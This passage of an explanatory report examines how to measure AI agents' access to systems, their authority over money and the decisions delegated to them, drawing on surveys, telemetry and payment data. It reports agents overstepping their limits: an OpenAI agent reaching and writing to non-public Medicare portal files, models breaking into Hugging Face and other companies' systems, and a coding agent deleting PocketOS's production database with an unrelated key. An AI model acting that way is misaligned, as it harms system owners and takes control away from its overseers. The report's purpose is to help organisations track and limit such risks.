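An inventory can easily miss both kinds of access. For example, a company with 40 agents might look for them in its identity provider, the system that manages its accounts and logins.

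| How the agents get access | Agents | Accounts the company finds for them |
|---|---|---|
| An account of their own | 10 | 10 |
| One of three shared service accounts | 12 | 3 |
| The rights of the employee who set them up | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 13 |

The 18 agents in the third row add no accounts because they use accounts their employees already had. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* gives further reasons why companies overlook such agents. They run on the platform where someone built them, so monitoring software on company laptops misses them, and their data often passes between cloud services without crossing the company's network. The logs show the employee's name, so it is hard to tell the employee's actions from the agent's.

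Outsiders can exploit old grants too. In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

### What telemetry shows

Help Net Security's figures come from Nudge Security, which monitors the cloud and AI tools its customers' employees use. Among organizations with at least one agent in November 2026, the median had seven agents, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents were spread over 15 platforms, each with its own permission settings, and most companies with agents used at least two of these platforms. Nudge found that agents often used an employee's access grant or key, but the article doesn't give a percentage, which would be the most useful figure for tracking.

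The median would also be a poor way to track change over time. It covers only organizations that have agents, so companies starting with a single agent would pull it down, just as new users can pull down a run-time percentile.

Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) contains one of the few repeated measurements. Salt sells protection for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It found infrastructure related to MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, in 16.7% of customer environments in January 2026 and 21.6% in August.

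The increase is stronger evidence of growing MCP use if Salt measured the same customers both times. In that case, a net of nearly 5% of them added MCP infrastructure in seven months. If Salt measured two different groups of, say, 300 customers each, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points in either direction. New customers may also have come to Salt because they were already using MCP.

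Recording only whether a company uses MCP also treats a company with one MCP server like a company with hundreds. Nightfall AI's *Nightfall Report* (2026), which analyses 88.9 million MCP events over three months, identifies 608 different MCP packages in use. One organization was running nearly 200 of them, and this measure would miss most of the growth inside a company like that.

Another set of telemetry covers employees, whose permissions agents may inherit. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), written with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, workers used only 4% of their permissions. An agent with a worker's full account could also use the permissions that the worker leaves unused. But the study did not include agents, and an OAuth grant usually gives an agent only part of an employee's access.

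The 4% is also difficult to interpret. Oso says that in most applications only four workers in 100 take any action, and that those who do use 17% of their permissions. If permissions were spread evenly, workers would then use only 0.7% of them:

4% × 17% ≈ 0.7%

The two figures could both be right if workers do most of their work in a few applications that account for many of the permissions. Alternatively, the 4% may count people instead of permissions, as Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) seems to suggest when it explains the headline. Either way, much of the unused access is to applications that people never open.

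Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it once, so someone who can read a thousand documents and reads one is treated as having fully used that permission. Oso therefore measures data access separately, and finds that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. It also finds that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

Both companies sell products that reduce excess access, and their data come from customers who already pay for such tools. They call the study the first of its kind, but Microsoft (2021) had already reported that more than 90% of identities in over 150 organizations used less than 5% of their cloud permissions. Well before companies had agents, they were granting people far more access than people used.

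### What companies say in surveys

Surveys can cover systems that no vendor monitors, but respondents often have limited knowledge of those systems. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

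Respondents said where agents interact with their organizations' systems:

| Environment | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Internal applications or APIs | 56% |
| Online business software | 49% |
| Cloud infrastructure | 44% |
| Data platforms | 37% |
| Build and development pipelines | 35% |
| Laptops and other devices | 34% |

With 228 respondents, the sampling error on the cloud figure is about six points either way, even if the sample was representative. The word "interact" covers both an agent that reads the monthly cloud bill and one that can delete every server. The survey also isn't entirely consistent, since 18% reported no use of agents, but only 15% said their organizations didn't use them in production.

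Respondents could choose several answers about the identities agents use. Just over half (52%) said agents use an application or workload identity, meaning an account for a piece of software, while 43% named shared service accounts, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. When Baron's team asked what usually determines an agent's access, only 18% said the agent's own permissions, while 23% said the permissions of the person making the request.

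Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) measures write access, a more informative category. Agents could write to collaboration tools at 53% of organizations, to email at 40%, to code repositories at 25% and to identity providers at 8%. The last figure may be the most important, because an agent that can change an identity provider may be able to give itself or other agents more access.

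Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, the password manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US companies with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in development or engineering. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 71% said agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that nobody revokes when the task ends.

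Atwell also writes that agents access unapproved data "at 41% of organizations", but 1Password surveyed individuals, several of whom may work for the same company. Atwell concedes that people can only make a best guess about what agents access. A third of the IT and security respondents had no idea how many agents or other non-human identities their company used.

Delinea (2026), which sells identity security, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organizations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Of the IT and security leaders, 87% said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. The question covered AI tools in general, so some of these cases may have involved ordinary chatbots.

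Delinea's data on standing access are more useful for a tracker. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the leaders said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that in half the cases the agent acted with the rights of whoever launched it. Delinea also found that checks at the moment of action were weakest in build pipelines and in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Coding agents may be able to change applications and infrastructure there.

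Leaders' confidence is a poor measure of what their agents can access. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave agents just the access required for the job.

### Why the surveys don't make a trend

Four surveys asked whether an agent had gone too far:

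| Survey | Sponsor | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Security | Salt Security | An unintended, unexpected or unauthorized action in the past year, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Agents exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| Cequence Security | Cequence Security | An action outside the intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
| Delinea | Delinea | An AI tool or agent accessed sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year | 87% |

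The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the apparent rapid deterioration down the last column may not be real. Salt surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Cequence's 202 respondents came from organizations that were deploying agents or only evaluating them. Delinea's 87% includes suspected cases, and Clubic says leaders had confirmed about three quarters of the cases in that figure. Confirmed cases would then account for about 65% of all the leaders, the same as Cequence's total.

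Press summaries can introduce errors, so a tracker should check the original reports. Cequence says 29% of its respondents had an incident with measurable business impact and another 36% had a near miss, which together make up the 65%. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* presents the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would mean that only about 19% of all respondents had such an incident.

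Even surveys from the same company may not be comparable. In March, Delinea (2026) surveyed over 2,000 IT decision-makers and reported that 59% of organizations lacked viable alternatives to standing privileged access. In September, it reported that 42% couldn't remove access automatically. The 17-point difference doesn't measure a drop in standing access, because the two surveys asked different questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's surveys may not be comparable with each other either, because different sponsors pay for them and help write the questions.

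None of the surveys described here appears to have repeated a question about agents' access with a comparable sample and published the result. The few repeated figures come from telemetry. Nudge Security's *AI adoption in practice* (2026) gives the earlier values for three of them.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Salt: customer environments with MCP infrastructure | 16.7% (January 2026) | 21.6% (August 2026) |
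| Nudge: organizations where it detected Anthropic | 77.8% (February 2026) | 94.5% (November 2026) |
| Nudge: organizations where it detected OpenAI | 96.0% (February 2026) | 96.9% (November 2026) |
| Nudge: prompts with pasted text or uploaded files | 17% (February 2026) | 18% (November 2026) |

Only Salt's measure has much to do with agents' connections, and it doesn't show what the agents can do with them. The OpenAI series is already near its maximum. Cyberhaven's *The 2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) also repeats a measure over time, and reports that adoption of Claude's desktop agent rose 1,233% between December 2025 and June 2026. It gives no starting level, so adoption could have risen from 0.1% of employees to 1.3%, or from 3% to 40%.

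### Access that nobody granted

These figures all concern access that someone gave an agent, directly or through an employee's account. In 2026, agents also got into systems without the owners' authorization. The case with the best-documented timing involves a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

An OpenAI research team was using an agent to look up public spending on medicine. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that the agent also wrote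 to files in the system. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI noticed while reviewing earlier model activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a general government mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |

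The government doesn't seem to have noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email. Marles also said the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared to be normal use, so a tracker should count one intrusion, not four.

Mynavi News reports that in July an OpenAI model broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It also reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. The public confirmation came about four months after the tests, but Google may have noticed the access much earlier.

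After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI started a review that uncovered the June intrusion. Without that review, the Medicare case might never have become public. A rise in reported incidents in the autumn of 2026 could therefore partly reflect companies searching their old logs. A tracker needs separate dates for when an incident happened, when someone noticed and when the public learned of it.

Agents can also exceed the access they were granted inside the company that uses them. Clubic reports that in April, a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS used a key unrelated to its task to delete the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds.

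### Why a count of grants is a lower bound

An inventory of the agent's grants would not have shown that the Medicare portal's non-public files or PocketOS's production database were reachable. An agent may therefore be able to reach more than its inventory lists. The inventory may also include expired grants or systems that a firewall blocks, so someone has to test the entries before treating their count as the minimum an agent can reach.

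The number of grants can move in the opposite direction from access. If a company replaces 20 narrow grants with one administrator account, the count falls while the agent's access grows. It is better to report how many systems agents can change, and which ones, than the total number of grants.

### A quarterly procedure

A company that wants a usable record of agents' access over time could start with an inventory of credentials, since agents that nobody runs any more may still have them. Cequence found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many had left working credentials behind. The inventory should cover the identity provider, stored keys, OAuth grants and the administration page of every platform where employees can build agents. For each credential, it should record which agents use it, whose rights it carries, what it can read or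 change, when it expires and who is responsible for it. The company can then check the people responsible against its list of current staff. In a survey of finance leaders, Delinea (2026) found that some agents had kept operating after the people who deployed them had left.

The next step is to compare each agent's permissions with those it used over the past 90 days. This only works if the logs distinguish the agent from its creator, so an agent that borrows an employee's permissions needs its own account first. Suppose the sales manager's Monday agent has 25 permissions and has used three. Of the 22 unused ones, 18 only allow reading and four allow changing, deleting or exporting records. Oso recommends starting with permissions like those four. Some unused permissions may still be necessary. An agent that files an annual tax return, for example, would not use its filing permission in most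 90-day periods, so the owner should check before removing it.

Then the company should time a revocation. In Baron's survey, 64% were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke an agent's access, but that is not a measurement. Help Net Security notes that some organizations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end an agent's session. In a drill with a harmless task, the log might look like this:

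| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Someone decides to stop the agent |
| 10:02 | An administrator disables its account |
| 10:47 | Its last open session ends |
| 11:15 | The last job it had queued finishes |

The time to revoke is 75 minutes, though a company that looked only at the account would record two minutes. The drill should include an agent that uses an employee's rights. Disabling that account would also lock the employee out, so the administrator has to find and remove the agent's own grant instead.

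The company should repeat all three steps every quarter with the same 90-day window and rules, and keep a list of the platforms it searched. The figures below are invented:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found | 40 | 45 |
| Agents on platforms searched in both quarters | 40 | 38 |
| Systems that agents can change | 9 | 12 |
| Slowest revocation | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |

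The total rose by five only because the company searched an additional platform and found seven agents there, while the number on the original platforms fell by two. The rise from 9 to 12 systems needs the same check, since the newly found agents may have had that access all along.

To track figures across many companies, survey organizations would need to keep their questions and samples stable. The Cloud Security Alliance could begin in January 2027 by repeating its question about cloud infrastructure to a similar group, with the same wording regardless of who sponsors the survey.

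## Measuring agents' authority over money

Money needs its own measures because an agent can exchange it for other kinds of access, such as server time, data or people's work, and because some payments can't be undone. An inventory of credentials doesn't show these differences, because it lists a bank login or cryptocurrency wallet like access to any other system that an agent can change.

### Steps of financial authority

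Suppose a research firm uses an agent to buy data. The firm can give it authority over money in steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What a person still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Fills a basket or drafts an invoice | The payment itself |
| Paying after consent | Pays once someone agrees to the amount and the seller | Each payment |
| Paying under a cap | Decides what to buy, up to a limit | The limit |
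| Trading | Decides what to buy and sell, and when | The rules of the account |
| Holding funds that nobody can freeze at once | Pays or trades from an account or wallet it controls | How much money goes in at the start |

The first three steps differ in the consent involved. For trading, a cap on each payment doesn't limit total losses. An agent that may spend 100 dollars per trade could buy something for 100 dollars and sell it for 90 forty times a day, losing 400 dollars a day without breaking the cap. A trading agent therefore also needs a limit on its total losses, and a tracker should record that limit.

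The last step is about whether anyone can stop the agent, so it can apply alongside any of the others. An agent might ask for consent to every payment but hold a wallet key that lets it pay without asking. Its balance can also grow without the owner's approval, because anyone can send money to a cryptocurrency address.

### What the payment schemes limit

Card networks are adapting their existing systems to agents. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which replaces the card number with a substitute number, called a token, and verifies that the buyer authorized the agent. The merchant and the bank that issued the card both know about the arrangement. A companion product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. Visa (2026) announced improved tokens and a directory of agents and merchants that it has verified.

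These schemes mainly establish who is paying and on whose behalf. The buyer or the bank still has to set limits on amount and duration. The bank can block the card, and the buyer can dispute a payment, but Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that dispute rules assume purchases at human speed. Liability when an agent buys the wrong thing is also unsettled.

Technology companies have published their own protocols. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes four. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorized an agent's purchases. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase while talking to an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, and x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase helped start, let software pay for services directly.

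With x402, the agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorization to transfer that amount, almost always in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee, all without a person reviewing the payment.

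| | Card token for an agent | x402 authorization | Wallet key held by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Set by the buyer or the bank | Fixed for one payment | The whole balance |
| Payee | Merchants that accept the card | One named address | Any address |
| Duration | Until the token expires or the bank cancels it | A period written into the authorization | Until the wallet is empty |
| Reversal | Possible through a dispute | Only if the seller refunds | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

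Each x402 authorization is tightly limited, but the agent signs them with its wallet key and can sign any number of them, so the protocol doesn't cap its daily spending. The wallet software has to set that cap, or the owner can keep very little money in the wallet. In an emergency, an owner with her own copy of the key can try to empty the wallet before the agent does.

Hodge points out that controls designed for human payments miss payments made by agents. An alert for any payment above $1,000 would not go off if an agent made a million payments of one cent, $10,000 in total.

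### The count of servers that can pay

The only public time series on agents' authority to pay comes from Stein's study of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Like the tool count, this number measures the supply of tools rather than their use.

Payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as the rest of MCP. Their number rose about 34-fold, while the total number of published tools rose 36-fold over the same 13 months. Counts of servers and tools aren't strictly comparable, though.

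The model that classified the servers placed each one on a scale of payment autonomy:

| Score | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments | File editing |
| 1 | Show payment information | Reading bank balances |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link | Sending an invoice link |
| 3 | Pay through a third party | Paying through Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly | Sending cryptocurrency from a wallet |

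The scale describes the route the money takes, not whether a person approves the payment. The software that runs the agent may ask for approval before using a server scored 4, and may let a server scored 3 spend freely. The difference between 3 and 4 is more informative about whether a payment can be reversed, since a payment company can often refund or block a payment and a blockchain can't.

The series misses some ways to pay because it gives browser and computer-use servers a score of 0, although an agent could use one to log in to a bank and make a transfer. It also gives a score of 0 to servers with too little documentation.

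The 1,578 figure is also ambiguous. Stein's text refers to servers that can execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers "with any tools for payments", which could include servers that only display invoices. If the count includes those, fewer than 1,578 servers can move money.

Six validators agreed with the model's scores 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. As with the general-purpose labels, the percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because payment servers are only about 8% of the collection under the wider reading. A validator who always answered "not payments" would have matched the model about 92% of the time. The split between scores therefore deserves little weight.

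Stein's summary again differs slightly from the paper, giving 46 servers in January 2025 and over 1,200 in January 2026. A tracker that combined the two versions would appear to show growth of up to 30% in a single month, from 1,200 to 1,578. Stein also notes a concentration in cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions may be irreversible.

### Why the Bank of England takes part

Cryptocurrency tools are part of the reason the Bank of England collaborates on this monitoring. Financial regulators want to know whether agents will shift payments towards channels with less oversight, fewer ways to reverse a mistake and greater scale. Stein also mentions a possible "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money at once because they react to the same news in the same way.

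Agent wallets, like calendar tools, could be seen early on GitHub. Coinbase's wallet server appeared there in January 2025 and became official in April. When Stein wrote, surveys of regulated companies had not yet detected agent wallets.

The Bank of England's concern about AI agents has grown during 2026. In April, its Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that threatened the whole financial system (CNA, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that a person was unlikely to be able to check every action (CNA, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). By November, the committee was warning that agents could amplify market swings and shortages of ready money (Business Quarter, *Bank warns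 over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). None of these assessments includes a count of agents' transactions.

### How much x402 volume is real

The x402 protocol has the most transaction data because anyone can read the blockchains it uses, but the number of payments is a poor measure of adoption. Facilitators pay the network fees, so one person with two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth thousands of times at almost no cost, a practice called wash trading.

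In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made over the 280 days to 23 June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain for x402. Most methods for detecting fake trading look for automated behaviour, but real agents are automated too and often pay the same tiny price repeatedly, so the researchers instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

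They first traced who had funded each wallet and grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder. Then they sorted the payments:

| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and payee were in the same group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
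| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets that paid almost only themselves made about 27 million of these payments, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. In another group, a funder supplied $10,000 to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. The recipient took in about $416,000 and returned 98% of it to the funder.

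Some of the internal payments may be real business, because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents would also fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent activity, from 187,861 dollars, the amount that reached sellers listed in the protocol's catalogue, to 20.3 million dollars, the amount they couldn't show to be fictitious. The lower figure is about 670 dollars a day.

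The measured value of x402 payments depends heavily on how they are defined. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorized USDC transfer, and treats its count as an upper bound. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that went through known facilitators. Without that condition, their count would have risen by less than 3%, but the total value would have been $772 million, more than 17 times as much.

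Even a real payment may not have been made by an agent. Hodge looked for agents' payments in data from three blockchains, covering 198.9 million payments worth 52.7 million dollars since May 2025. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left 25.6 million dollars. He then applied two tests for agents. Wallets passed the looser test if their payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller.

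Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, passed the tests. Hodge estimates that agents recently spent only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. He acknowledges that the tests may exclude many real agents, since an agent that buys the same forecast every morning at the same price looks like a simple script.

| Source | Period | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
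| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 44.1 million dollars | 0.19 to 20.3 million dollars independent |
| Visa and the data company Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | Higher than the screened total | 15.0 million dollars without known wash and test activity |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | 52.7 million dollars | 0.15 to 1.9 million dollars apparently from agents |

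The last column doesn't show a decline, because each source excluded different things. Visa, which paid for its research, says the average payment on x402 and MPP is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply about 14 cents on x402 ($15.0 million over 109.6 million payments) and 22 cents on MPP ($25,000 over 115,000 payments). Perhaps the typical payment is tiny and a few larger ones raise the average.

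Screening methods can also change. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis classified an average of 64% of x402 transactions as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day. In another article, Four Pillars says the share fell from around 90% early on to the 20% range. Artemis keeps its rules secret to prevent evasion and continues to refine them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from cleaner traffic rather than new rules.

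None of these sources shows whether a person chose the purchase. A developer might write a script that buys one forecast a day, or give an agent five dollars and let it decide which data to buy. Both can leave the same record. To distinguish the two cases, a tracker would need the instructions that the payer's software received, which only its owner or the wallet provider might have.

### What the card networks disclose

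Card payments are more likely to be real purchases, but the card networks publish very little about them. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions in controlled pilots, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. These purchases were real, but companies arranged them as tests, so they aren't evidence of demand from shoppers.

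Almost a year later, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said on a results call that agentic volumes were growing every week but not yet significant, The Paypers reports. He gave no number. Visa extended its testing programme to merchants and payment processors in November 2026, with more than 140 participants. That figure counts companies preparing for agents' payments, so it could double without any increase in purchases.

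Visa's experiments also show why consent matters. In its shopping benchmark, 22 AI models each made three attempts at 15 simulated shopping tasks. Visa reports that 42.8% of the runs failed and that 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So in about 23% of all runs, the model bought something that didn't meet the customer's needs or bought it without asking enough questions. A customer who approves each payment could refuse some of these purchases. An agent with only a spending cap would complete every one that fell within the cap.

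### Agents that seem to trade

Evidence on trading is even more limited. In the sample of API tool calls for its February study, Anthropic found a cluster that it described as autonomously executing cryptocurrency trades for profit. Claude gave the cluster an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, among the highest in the sample, but a risk score of only 2.2.

Anthropic couldn't determine whether anyone executed the trades. An agent connected to a practice account sends the same order as one connected to a real exchange, and may get the same kind of reply. Claude assigned the low risk score from the same limited context, so the score can't establish whether the trades were real. Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few customers or calls, so more than a handful of customers were giving agents this kind of task, but the cluster doesn't show how much money was at stake, if any.

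To find out, someone would have to match the orders with an exchange's records, which neither Anthropic nor the exchange can do alone. Regulators may be better placed because they can ask the firms they supervise. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, but Breeden said that in trading they mostly use it for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The 52% figure therefore doesn't show how many agents can place orders.

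### Indicators worth tracking

Five indicators would cover most of what a tracker needs to know about agents' authority over money. Public data exist for only some of them, and those data are incomplete.

| Indicator | Closest public data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with spending authority | Stein's count of payment servers | Shows supply, not agents |
| Cap per payment and per day | None | Owners and wallet providers hold the settings |
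| Share of payments without consent | x402, where no person reviews individual payments | No figures for cards or bank transfers |
| Share of payments that can be reversed | Can be inferred from the payment method | No totals across methods |
| Agents' share of all transactions | Estimates for x402 only | Card networks publish no volumes |

The number of wallets is a poor substitute for the number of agents with spending authority. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying wallets on Base. The top 112 wallets accounted for more than half of the payments, as did the top three operators when the wallets were grouped by operator.

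Card networks could supply some of the missing data, since their tokens identify payments that agents start. Each quarter, they could publish the number and value of those payments, the share that a person approved individually, and the share that customers disputed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority might require such data. It plans a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

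Stein suggests monitoring agents' share of all transactions, which needs to be measured by both number and value. Suppose people at a company make 1,000 payments a month averaging $50, while its agents make 100,000 payments of one cent. Agents make 99% of the company's payments but move only 2% of its money. If the company then lets an agent pay a $50,000 invoice, agents' share of payments barely changes, but their share of the money rises to about 50%.

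## Measuring which decisions are delegated

The same spending cap can apply to an agent that orders a part someone has chosen and to one that decides for itself what the company should buy. To capture that difference, a tracker has to record which decisions people have delegated to the agent.

### Steps, methods, tasks and goals

An agent that manages a bicycle shop's stock could be making any of four kinds of choice, and different people could overrule it on each.

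| Kind of choice | Example | Who could overrule the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Email the supplier or fill in its web form | Usually nobody in time, because the step takes seconds |
| Method | Compare three quotes or reorder from the usual supplier | The buyer, if she sees the plan before the order goes out |
| Task | Restock brake pads this week or clear out old helmets | The manager, if she reads the agent's task list |
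| Goal | Earn the most per shelf or never run out of common parts | The owner, who may only notice the change in the results |

As with single actions, a person can overrule a choice only if she learns of it in time and has the authority to change it. For each kind of choice, a tracker should therefore record which role can overrule it and by what deadline, not just "human oversight: yes".

Control over one kind of choice doesn't guarantee control over the others. If the agent had decided to maximize earnings per shelf, it might stop buying cheap inner tubes. A manager who approved every order would find nothing wrong, because orders don't list what the agent chose not to buy. The owner might also set the goal herself and never learn that the agent meets it by making false promises to suppliers.

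### Why decisions are hard to count

Decisions have no standard unit, unlike minutes, tool calls and dollars. One person might count "reorder brake pads" as one decision, while another might count the supplier, quantity, price and delivery date as four.

In Anthropic's June study of Claude Code, cited above for its actions per prompt, the measured share of delegated decisions depends heavily on which decisions are counted. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

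Suppose a typical session contains 10 planning decisions, of which people make 7, and 30 execution decisions, of which people make 6. People then make 13 of the 40 decisions, or about 33%. If the model had split the same execution work into 90 decisions and people still made 20% of them, people would have made 25 of 100 decisions, or 25%. The overall human share would have dropped although nobody had delegated anything more. The planning and execution shares are therefore only useful when reported separately, as Anthropic does.

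Planning covers the choice of task, the choice of method and the standard for success, so a user who picks the task and leaves the approach to Claude can get the same score as one who does the opposite. Anthropic also published only one average for October 2025 to April 2026, so the study can't show whether people are keeping fewer planning decisions than before. The work changed over those months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Measuring a trend in delegated decisions would require comparing sessions of the same kind.

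One result suggests that the number of actions per prompt could be an easier way to track how much planning users delegate. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. If the number rises among the same users doing the same kind of work, they may be handing over more of the planning, and a sample of their sessions is worth reading to check.

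Approval records can hide who made a choice. Suppose a shop's agent looks at 40 suppliers and shows three to the buyer, who picks one. The log records the buyer's decision, but the agent eliminated the other 37 suppliers, and the buyer can't tell whether the best one was among them. Anyone tracking delegation needs to know who drew up the shortlist to interpret the log entry.

Delegation can also change the total number of decisions. If a manager used to review prices twice a year and an agent now adjusts 2,000 prices every night, the agent makes almost all pricing decisions. But people never made most of those decisions, so the agent's share greatly overstates how much they gave up. The manager gave up choosing prices at her two yearly reviews, unless she now sets limits for the agent instead.

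### What organizations say they have handed over

In October 2026, Illumio, which sells tools for controlling which systems can connect to each other, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organizations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live production environment with nobody checking its work.

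The 70% figure comes from respondents comparing today's rules with their memory of last year's. People who have spent a year hearing about agents may remember the old rules as stricter than they were. The figure also doesn't measure how much the rules changed, because a company that lets an agent reset passwords counts the same as one that lets it approve loans.

Illumio's question relies on respondents' memory of earlier rules, so repeating it wouldn't establish a trend either. If 70% said yes again in October 2027, most companies might have loosened their rules a second time, or respondents might be thinking of the same change as before.

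The question about production environments would work better because it concerns the present. If Illumio asked it again with the same wording, the two results could be compared without relying on anyone's memory. With 1,100 respondents each time, a difference of less than about four points could be chance. "Would let" still measures willingness, so it would be better to ask whether an agent can make such a change in production today.

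Respondents may not know this either. In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Like the sponsors of the access surveys described earlier, Illumio sells a remedy for the problem it reports. When naming their two main controls, respondents least often chose explicit limits on what an agent may do. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, recommends such limits in the same article.

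Companies that sell agents also benefit from high adoption figures. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on a survey of over 500 technical leaders in late 2025, describes organizations using agents for work well beyond chat and single-step automation. Sellers of agents and sellers of protection both gain from such findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for what it does, while the head of security should control what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. The person who answers for a decision may therefore be unable to overrule it in time, so a tracker should record both people.

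McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue are scaling agents, up from 27% when McKinsey asked the same question a year earlier. This is better evidence of change than Illumio's 70% because it compares answers from two years. But it measures how widely companies use agents, and a company could scale up an agent that sorts email without letting it decide anything important.

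### Records of delegated work

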